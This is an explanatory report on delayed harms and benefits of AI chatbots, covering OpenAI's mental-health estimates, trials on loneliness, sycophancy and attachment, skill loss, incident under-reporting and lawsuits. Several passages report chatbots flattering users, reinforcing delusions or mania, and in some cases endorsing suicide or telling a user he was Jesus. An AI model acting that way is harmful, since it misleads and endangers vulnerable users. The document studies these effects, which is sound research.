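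The weekly figure also doesn't show what share of users are affected over a year. In a fixed group of people who use ChatGPT every week, the yearly share would still be 0.07% if the same individuals showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, but 52 times as high, or 3.6%, if no one showed them in more than one week. The true share must be between the two, and OpenAI would have to follow users from week to week to narrow the range. It would still miss people who had stopped using ChatGPT, perhaps because they were in hospital.

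When a problem is this rare, small classifier errors can greatly distort estimates of how common it is. Suppose seven in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that found all seven but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users would flag about 17 people, more than double the true number. If it instead flagged nobody wrongly but missed half the real cases, its count would be half the true number. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off between false flags and missed cases in a footnote but didn't publish its classifier's error rates.

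Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, so they searched the centre's medical records. They found that AI-induced psychosis was rare overall and most common among people having their first episode of psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which was based on conversations, because a worrying message isn't a diagnosis and many people in distress never see a psychiatrist. Records can also miss cases in which no one asked about chatbots.

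Meanwhile, OpenAI was under pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing again. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that in mid-November OpenAI released models it described as warmer and more conversational. The tests published two weeks earlier covered the previous model, so OpenAI had to establish the new one's safety separately.

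### What OpenAI has said since

In 2026, OpenAI paid more attention to problems that develop slowly. In February, its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health and announced a feature that lets adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify when the user may need support. By then a California court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, and OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerged there. In May, OpenAI added safeguards for risks that emerge across several conversations.

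In September, OpenAI published a set of test conversations developed with more than 80 mental health experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies, so less was known about how models handle everything else, such as difficult relationships and everyday stress. This is a considerable change from April 2025, when none of OpenAI's pre-release checks measured sycophancy. But a better test of conversations still can't show what happens to users afterwards.

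Independent evidence supports OpenAI's claim that its models now respond better. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models including GPT-4o. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, though some still helped with creative writing that appeared to be about the user's own death.

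Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so a rate of 36% doesn't mean a model fails a third of real people in crisis. Transluce also had to test the older models through the interface for software developers because the consumer apps, where the models may have behaved differently, no longer offered them. Simulated users also can't recover or get worse after the chat ends.

Users can take a long time to report what happened to them. Michael Lines alleges that weeks of conversations with ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania that nearly killed him. It took him six months to feel ready to read the logs, and he sued OpenAI in July 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026).

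## Which delayed harms and benefits have longer studies of AI use found?

To find out how a chatbot's users are doing a month later, researchers have to follow them outside the chat, or take the chatbot away and see what changes. Several teams have done this since 2025, but most of their studies lasted two to four weeks. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled studies of chatbot users, the longest of which ran for 12 weeks. Nobody has measured the effects of several years of chatbot use. A few surveys cover a year, but their participants chose how much to use AI, so its effects are hard to separate from other causes.

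### Loneliness and time with other people

The trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab helped change the company's view of ChatGPT in 2025. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and analysed the results for 981 of them. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

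On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have talked more because something else made them lonelier during the trial. Participants also talked to ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to it for hours.

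A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), describes how OpenAI followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for a longer period of three months. That part of the research tracked how much they used it, but not whether they became lonelier.

A deactivation experiment takes AI away from some people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected any ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

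Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group without AI than in the control group. A drop of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The group without AI also had more in-person contact, and the gap in daily social contacts widened as the two weeks went on. Some people asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of consulting a chatbot. The group's mood and general well-being didn't measurably change.

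Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This could be a lasting benefit of the break, but people who had taken the long break also reported using AI less afterwards than the control group did, so they may have partly continued the break. ChatGPT usage data, which about half the participants shared, showed no clear difference in use between the groups. People who had taken the long break also felt more competent and more autonomous at the follow-up, although neither difference was detectable when the break ended.

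The follow-up results are missing 24% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks and 34% of the control group, who had less reason to stay because their bonus was about $6 instead of $80. The whole difference at follow-up would disappear if the missing control participants were half a standard deviation less lonely than those who stayed and the missing people in the other group were typical. Dropout probably doesn't explain everything, because that would be a large gap and Zhao and colleagues got similar results for the end of the break when they reweighted the data to allow for dropout. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most dependent users might refuse to do.

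The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their daily time on it made no detectable difference. This would fit the idea that people slowly lose the habit of asking each other for help. If so, a developer who studied only new users would underestimate the effect. But people who opened accounts early may differ from later users in other ways, so the comparison can't establish how the effect grows.

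### When a chatbot always agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied sycophancy in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They used different instructions to make three versions of GPT-4o, one that agreed with users, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with one of these versions, and a fourth group had no chatbot. About 16% of the people with a chatbot dropped out, compared with 10% of those without one.

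Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the agreeable one felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did, so the chatbot seems to have changed how they felt about that time. They also came to regard the chatbot as almost as good a source of personal advice as their friends and family, a shift that appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

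In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, and 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They said it understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful. A developer who compared these versions by ratings or user choice would probably have released the one that made people less satisfied with each other. Complaints probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, since someone who finds a sister's advice a little disappointing is unlikely to blame a chatbot.

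The difference in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to treat that measure as exploratory. They also chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The average effect could be much smaller for a sycophantic chatbot that people use mostly for spreadsheets.

### Surveys over a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and got answers from 439 of them about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using the service, so the researchers heard from some of the users whom the company could no longer observe. But they lost 63% of their original sample.

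People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. The statistical link mainly involved spending less time with other people in person, but it was weak, with no estimated indirect effect larger than 0.03 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, social contact and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and turned to the chatbot afterwards.

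Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to separate these two directions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries, four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people began to use chatbots more for company, they later tended to report more loneliness on a single question about feeling isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, the only clear result was that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise caution.

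Over shorter periods, chatbots can relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily conversations. This doesn't contradict the longer studies, because a chatbot might make someone feel less lonely every evening while making them less likely to call a friend. Ratings would then show the relief but not the lost friendship.

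### Growing attachment to a less appealing chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether people can become attached to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adjusting its internal calculations. The warmest joked, displayed emotion and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

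After the first conversation, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because users found the warm versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging. At that rate the gap would close after about 11 more sessions, though nobody tested whether it did. Training on first impressions would therefore overvalue warmth compared with users' later ratings, and undervalue chatbots that people learn to like.

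Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the AI. Each week, they rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Users of the warm versions gave ratings 6 points higher on average, and their ratings rose faster over the month. A month of warm conversations also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future and slightly more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. Kirk and colleagues found neither effect in a second trial, in which people had only one conversation.

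Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, so it may partly be a reaction to the approaching loss of the chatbot rather than a sign of steadily growing attachment. Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. That figure alone is not alarming, because roughly a quarter of people would show this combination if liking and wanting rose or fell at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence, because about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one.

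The warm versions briefly improved people's mood but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, and the trial was large enough that an effect bigger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. Users who discussed personal and emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than users who discussed British politics. A rough comparison with people in the one-conversation trial suggests that this gap arose because the political conversations helped, not because the emotional ones did harm.

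A developer could detect the falling appeal from ratings, but only by comparing the same users' ratings over several weeks. An average across all users would mix ratings from long-term users who have grown tired of the model with ratings from new users who are still enthusiastic.

### Skills after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from doctors. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, reviewed in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the software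 was introduced and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

With the software switched on, the rate in the later period was 25.3%, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. A manufacturer that compared examinations from that period with and without its product would find rates of 25.3% and 22.4% and conclude that the software helped. It would miss the fall from 28.4% because the doctors in its comparison group had also been using the product. An A/B test can have the same flaw if people use both versions, or if the users of one version change how everyone around them works.

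Even with the software's help, doctors found adenomas at a lower rate than before it arrived, so the rate may have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas rather than because doctors lost skill. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded but couldn't adjust for others.

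*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The analysis covers 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025 and counts those in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
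|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was clearly better or worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' skills may have declined only while they were regularly using the software, and that such a loss may fade once they no longer have it. If so, a hospital that tests its doctors months after abandoning a tool would miss the harm.

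The Norwegian results also do not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, they are consistent with any change between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A fall to 23% would be almost as large as the drop in the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study.

Experiments with students can more clearly separate how much AI helps with a task from how much students learn. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, let nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4, then gave them an exam without it. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students with only their books and notes, but 17% worse in the exam. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved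 practice scores by 127% and left exam results about the same. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less, so their ratings wouldn't have warned its developer. Their teachers might have noticed poor marks within weeks, but would have had no obvious reason to report them to OpenAI.

AI can also teach people things they remember. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant made them about 15% more productive on average, and the least experienced gained most. When it broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The agents could read each suggestion and see how the customer reacted, whereas a student who copies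 an answer may never work through the problem.

Code written quickly with AI may slow programmers down later, when someone has to change it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. The projects that adopted Cursor produced much more code at first, but the gain faded after about two months. Warnings from automatic quality checks rose by roughly 30% and code complexity by roughly 40%, and both increases persisted. The researchers estimate that these problems then slowed the projects down.

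An experiment found that developers took about as long to extend AI-assisted code as code written without AI. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg and colleagues had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, add a feature to a program with or without an AI assistant. Other developers then extended the resulting code without AI. The assistant had cut the time for the original work by about 30%. The task was small, and the results may differ for a project that accumulates AI-assisted code for a year. Coding agents have also improved greatly since 2025, so they may now introduce more of the problems in a codebase and also do more of the maintenance.

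### Benefits that take years to appear

Research on diabetes shows how misleading a short study can be when a treatment's harms come before its benefits. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) randomly assigned 1,441 Americans and Canadians with type 1 diabetes to ordinary treatment or to much stricter control of blood sugar. Strict control immediately made dangerous episodes of low blood sugar two to three times as common. Its main expected benefit was less damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

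Among patients with no eye damage at the start, the two groups developed it at similar rates for about three years. Among patients who already had some, strict control appeared to worsen it during the first year. When the trial ended in 1993, after an average of six and a half years, strict control had cut the risk of new eye damage by 76% and slowed existing damage by 54%. Someone who stopped observing after a year would have seen more emergencies and more eye damage, and would have concluded that the treatment was harmful.

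The effect on the heart took even longer to appear. There were too few heart attacks and strokes during the trial to draw a conclusion, but the researchers kept following the patients in a study called EDIC. After the trial, blood sugar levels in the two groups became nearly the same, but by 2005, an average of 17 years after patients had joined, 31 people in the strict group had had a cardiovascular event, compared with 52 in the other group.

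The benefits of Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment, were similarly delayed. Between 1994 and 1998, it offered vouchers to randomly chosen families in public housing so they could move to less poor neighbourhoods. Adults who moved didn't earn more, so for years the experiment seemed to have done little for family incomes. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) then used tax records to examine the children's earnings. Those who had moved before the age of 13 were earning about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families got no voucher. Children who had moved as teenagers gained nothing and may have lost slightly. Researchers couldn't detect the benefit until the youngest children had grown up.

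These examples prove that benefits can appear late, but not that AI has any late benefits. ChatGPT has been public for only four years, and researchers have followed few of its possible benefits for more than two months.

*Personal advice.* In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and about 95% returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later. Of those who had sought advice about health, work or relationships, 76% said they had followed it. In the control group, who had talked only about their hobbies, 60% said the same, which suggests that people are quick to report following advice. Seeking advice briefly lowered well-being, but by the follow-up there was no difference from the control group. Some benefits could still come later, since changes such as finding a new job usually take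 more than a few weeks. The trial also can't show the effects of bad advice, because the researchers filtered out replies that looked harmful. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen one.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6 points among Therabot users and by fewer than 3 among people on a waiting list. Four weeks later, the difference between the groups was about the same. This is good evidence that the benefit outlasts the main course of treatment, but eight weeks is short for an illness that often returns after months. Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, we also can't tell whether it works better than a weekly call from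 a friend.

*False beliefs.* In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it with specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This is one of the most durable benefits measured in AI users. However, the researchers had instructed the model to argue, and participants had agreed to listen. Outside a study, people may switch to a more agreeable chatbot instead of hearing the arguments.

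*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class, and in less time. But the students were tested immediately after the lesson, so we don't know whether they remembered more a year later. The Turkish results are a reason not to assume that good performance will last.

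Software that helps doctors find more adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancerous, should eventually prevent cancers. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with such software and 36.7% without it. But many of the extra growths are tiny and might never have become dangerous. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that long-term studies of deaths from bowel cancer are still lacking.

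A company may have to retrain its staff and reorganise its work before a new technology pays off. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how measured productivity dips while the company spends time and money on these changes, then rises above its old level. A developer who surveyed business customers during the dip would hear mostly about cost and disruption. But a company that was wasting its money would give the same answers, so a dip alone isn't evidence that productivity will later rise.

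### Would a developer have noticed?

Most of these researchers measured outcomes that developers don't routinely collect, such as loneliness, exam results and what doctors find without AI. Few compared these outcomes with ratings, user reports or incidents, so the last column of the table is mostly an inference from how those signals work. The times are often upper limits, because researchers can detect an effect only on the days they measure it.

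| Outcome | When it appeared | Direction | Would ratings, reports or incidents have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More loneliness with everyday AI use | Within two weeks of a break from AI | Small harm | No, since users had no reason to connect the two |
| Less satisfaction with other people after sycophantic advice | Within three weeks | Small harm | No, ratings favoured the sycophantic version |
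| Attachment to a warm chatbot | Within four weeks | Possible harm | No, and more use would look like success |
| Declining appeal of a warm chatbot | Over four weeks | Smaller benefit than first ratings suggest | Yes, if the developer compared the same users' ratings over time |
| Doctors finding fewer adenomas without AI | Within three months | Possible harm | No, comparing AI on with AI off made the software look helpful |
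| Worse exam results after practising with a chatbot | At the first exam without it | Harm | No, students didn't notice |
| More complex code | Over several months | Harm in one study, no cost in another | Perhaps, if programmers blamed the tool |
| Weaker belief in conspiracy theories | At once, and still present after two months | Benefit | Partly, but not how long it lasted |
| Fewer symptoms of depression | After four weeks, and still present after eight | Benefit | Partly, but users can't tell how they would have felt without it |
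| Fewer deaths from bowel cancer | Years, not yet measured | Unknown | No, nobody can report a cancer they never got |
| Higher productivity after reorganisation | Possibly years | Benefit after an initial cost | No, early reports would mostly describe the cost |

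## Do incident reports make harm look smaller or larger than it is?

Incident reports leave out most harms, but they can also include harms wrongly attributed to a product. Both errors can affect the same product, so a developer can't tell from the number of reports alone whether the true number of harms is higher or lower.

A harm has to pass through several steps before it is counted as an incident. Suppose a chatbot causes 10,000 cases of an acute harm, such as poisoning within hours of wrong advice about a medicine, and 10,000 cases of a slow one, such as losing touch with friends over a year. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the cases that passed the previous step.

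| Step | Acute harm | Cases left | Slow harm | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 95% | 9,500 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Connects it with the chatbot | 80% | 7,600 | 10% | 300 |
| Knows where to report it | 50% | 3,800 | 50% | 150 |
| Reports it | 50% | 1,900 | 20% | 30 |
| Is believed | 80% | 1,520 | 30% | 9 |

The two harms are equally common, but the acute one appears about 170 times as often in the developer's records. Most of the slow cases drop out in the first two steps, before anyone considers complaining. Nora would get past the first step because she would notice the tax bill. But by November she might blame herself, or forget that the idea came from a chatbot she no longer uses.

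### How many drug side effects go unreported?

Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in on their own initiative. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with the side effects found by more intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had gone unreported, so a regulator would have to multiply its count by about 17 to get the true number. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 6 to 50. No single correction would work for every drug, and an AI developer has even less basis for choosing one.

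Even for serious reactions, studies of particular drugs found that a median of 85% of cases went unreported. Doctors can hardly overlook toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Yet Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review cites an Australian centre that reported 72% of its severe skin reactions, which shows that much higher reporting rates are possible.

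These figures probably understate how many side effects go unreported. The intensive monitoring could count only side effects that somebody recognised, so a harm that no one connected with the drug is missing from both sides of the comparison. In a Finnish survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 43 of the 55 professionals who had never reported a side effect said they had never recognised one.

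Other reports fail at later steps. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that about a third of health professionals didn't know how to report a side effect. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. Many patients didn't know that they could report, and some assumed that only safe drugs reach the market. Others thought reporting would take too long, had simply stopped taking the medicine, or had heard nothing back after earlier reports. Allan Brooks had a similar experience to this last group when he wrote to OpenAI three times about his delusions.

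Nobody has measured the corresponding shares for chatbots. A developer may learn of a larger share of acute harms than a drug regulator does, because it has the conversations and can search them for danger without waiting for a report. It probably learns of a smaller share of slow harms. A patient with a rash sees a doctor trained to ask about medicines, but someone who has become lonelier may not see anyone about it, and few of the people they do see will ask about a chatbot.

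### Why developers hear about crises

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, argue that this imbalance affects which harms developers work on. They write about healthcare AI, where developers have concentrated on suicide and self-harm, and they attribute developers' handling of these harms to the harms' visibility and legal risk. Over weeks or months, a chatbot may also make a user more dependent, help them avoid what they fear, or strengthen a distorted belief, without giving a single reply that a filter would flag.

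Legal risk also pushes companies to focus on visible harms. A lawyer can show a court the date and exact words of one reply that encouraged a suicidal user, but would find it much harder to build a case on a thousand replies that were each slightly too agreeable. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a stronger reason to fix the first problem, even if the second affects many more people.

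The paper makes an argument but doesn't measure how developers divide their effort. It acknowledges that attention to crises has led to important improvements in detecting them. Developers don't entirely ignore slow harms. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, for example, included emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It is reasonable to give priority to deaths, but a shortage of reports doesn't show that slow harms are rare.

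### When publicity raises the count

In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers and then television reported that some patients felt worse on it, although the authorities said the old and new versions were pharmaceutically identical. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) counted the side-effect reports that the national monitoring centre received.

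| Average reports per month | Before any coverage | During the television coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 6 | 79 |
| Suicidal thoughts, mentioned on television | 0.4 | 24 |
| Dizziness, not mentioned on television | 0.2 | 7 |

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to, or blame a medicine for symptoms they would have had anyway. That is plausible, but fuller reporting of real side effects could also explain the roughly thirteenfold rise in total reports. If patients and doctors had previously reported only 6% of side effects, as in the median study in Hazell and Shakir's review, reporting all of them would have raised the count almost seventeenfold. News coverage can prompt people to report real harms they had kept to themselves and, in the same month, prompt mistaken reports.

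France had a larger episode the same year, after the manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of the thyroid drug Levothyrox. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* reports that patients reported about 32,000 side effects amid widespread media coverage, equal to 42% of all those collected in a year. Researchers who examined the reports found no pharmacological explanation.

Melamed, Parsi-Zahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, tried to separate publicity from the real effects of semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug in Ozempic and Wegovy. In the US database, panic attacks made up 6.7 of every 10,000 semaglutide reports from 2018 to 2022, and 42 of every 10,000 in the next two years. European regulators opened a widely reported safety review in July 2023. Over the whole period, reports about semaglutide were five times as likely to mention panic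 attacks as those about dulaglutide, a similar drug. Among reports from before the review, after adjustment for age, sex and the reason for treatment, the ratio was 1.4, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The earlier reports included few panic attacks, so they can't rule out a real effect. But Melamed and colleagues also reviewed randomised trials and studies that followed patients, and found no consistent increase. They stress that a database of reports can't show how common a side effect is, because it doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble.

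Publicity about chatbots could have the same effect. After news coverage of delusions among ChatGPT users, some families may have recognised an illness they couldn't explain before, and others may have blamed ChatGPT for an illness that began before anyone in the household used it. A developer that saw complaints triple that month wouldn't know whether its latest model was worse. The dates when the problems began could help it tell, because a worse model should cause more new cases, not just more reports of old ones.

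### Coincidence among a billion users

When more than a billion people use a product, many of them will suffer tragedies that it had no part in. About 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. UN News (2025) gives the global rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died by suicide at that rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, the expected number of deaths would be

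1,200,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 107,000 a year

or about 2,000 a week. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health, so this is only a rough guide. The rate for the Eastern Mediterranean, 4.0 per 100,000, would give 48,000 deaths a year, and the rate for Africa, 11.5, would give 138,000.

Some of these people would have told ChatGPT about their despair, as others tell a friend or write in a diary. If one in 100 did, more than 1,000 families a year could find such a conversation after a death that ChatGPT hadn't caused.

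The calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because a few dozen known cases are compatible with it either raising or lowering the suicide rate among its users by 1%. That would mean about 1,100 more or fewer deaths each year, and nobody could report the deaths that were prevented. If a chatbot encouraged someone's suicide plan or advised them not to tell their family, the conversation is evidence of a serious fault, whatever the overall rate.

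A very large A/B test could show whether a new version changes the suicide rate, if the company used official records to count deaths in both groups, including deaths among people who had stopped using the product. The test would need about 19 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference, but fewer than 300,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a doubling. ChatGPT has enough users for either test, but OpenAI would need access to death records, and it couldn't ethically keep giving people a version that it suspected was dangerous.

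Drug regulators already make such comparisons. The FDA received reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking semaglutide and related drugs, but the reports alone could not show whether the drugs increased the risk. To find out, the FDA (2026) combined results from 91 placebo-controlled trials, which had 107,910 patients in total. It also used insurance records to compare people who had started one of these drugs with people who had started a different kind of diabetes drug, about 2.2 million people in all. It found no increased risk in either analysis, and in January 2026 it asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal behaviour from three products.

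### Why crashes are easier to count

Driverless cars avoid most of these problems. A crash happens at a known moment, the car's sensors record it, and nobody has to work out months later which product was involved. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, reports that US regulators have required developers to submit crash data within a day. The developer also knows how far its cars have driven, so it can calculate a crash rate. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had compared more than 270 million driverless miles with the record of comparable human drivers and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes.

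Waymo did the analysis itself, and the choice of comparable drivers affects the result. Its crash record also can't show slow effects of robotaxis, such as people walking less. But an outsider can at least check a claim about crashes per mile. Public databases of AI failures usually list failures without recording how much people used the systems. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-governmental project, accepts voluntary reports about any AI system. ChatGPT had 12 times as many weekly users in September 2026 as in November 2023, so incidents could have risen twelvefold between those dates with no change in the risk to each user.

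Chatbots also have no obvious equivalent of miles. To calculate how often mistakes like Nora's happen, the developer would need to know how many people asked about payroll. To calculate how often people become dependent on a chatbot, it would need to know how many had used it heavily for months. OpenAI could estimate both numbers from its own records, but the public can't.

### Lawsuits as a late signal

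Lawsuits can reveal harms that other channels miss, but they take years to do so. Instagram had been public for 13 years when 42 state attorneys general sued its owner, Meta, in 2023. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026. ChatGPT had been public for three and a half years when Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. By October, OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

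On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by agreeing with them and imitating compassion, and that it misled the public about the risks. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

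Eight suits filed on one day drew on much of the same evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states coordinated their action, share the same lawyers, and filed complaints with long identical passages. Anyone who added the suits to a database as eight incidents would have counted that shared evidence eight times.

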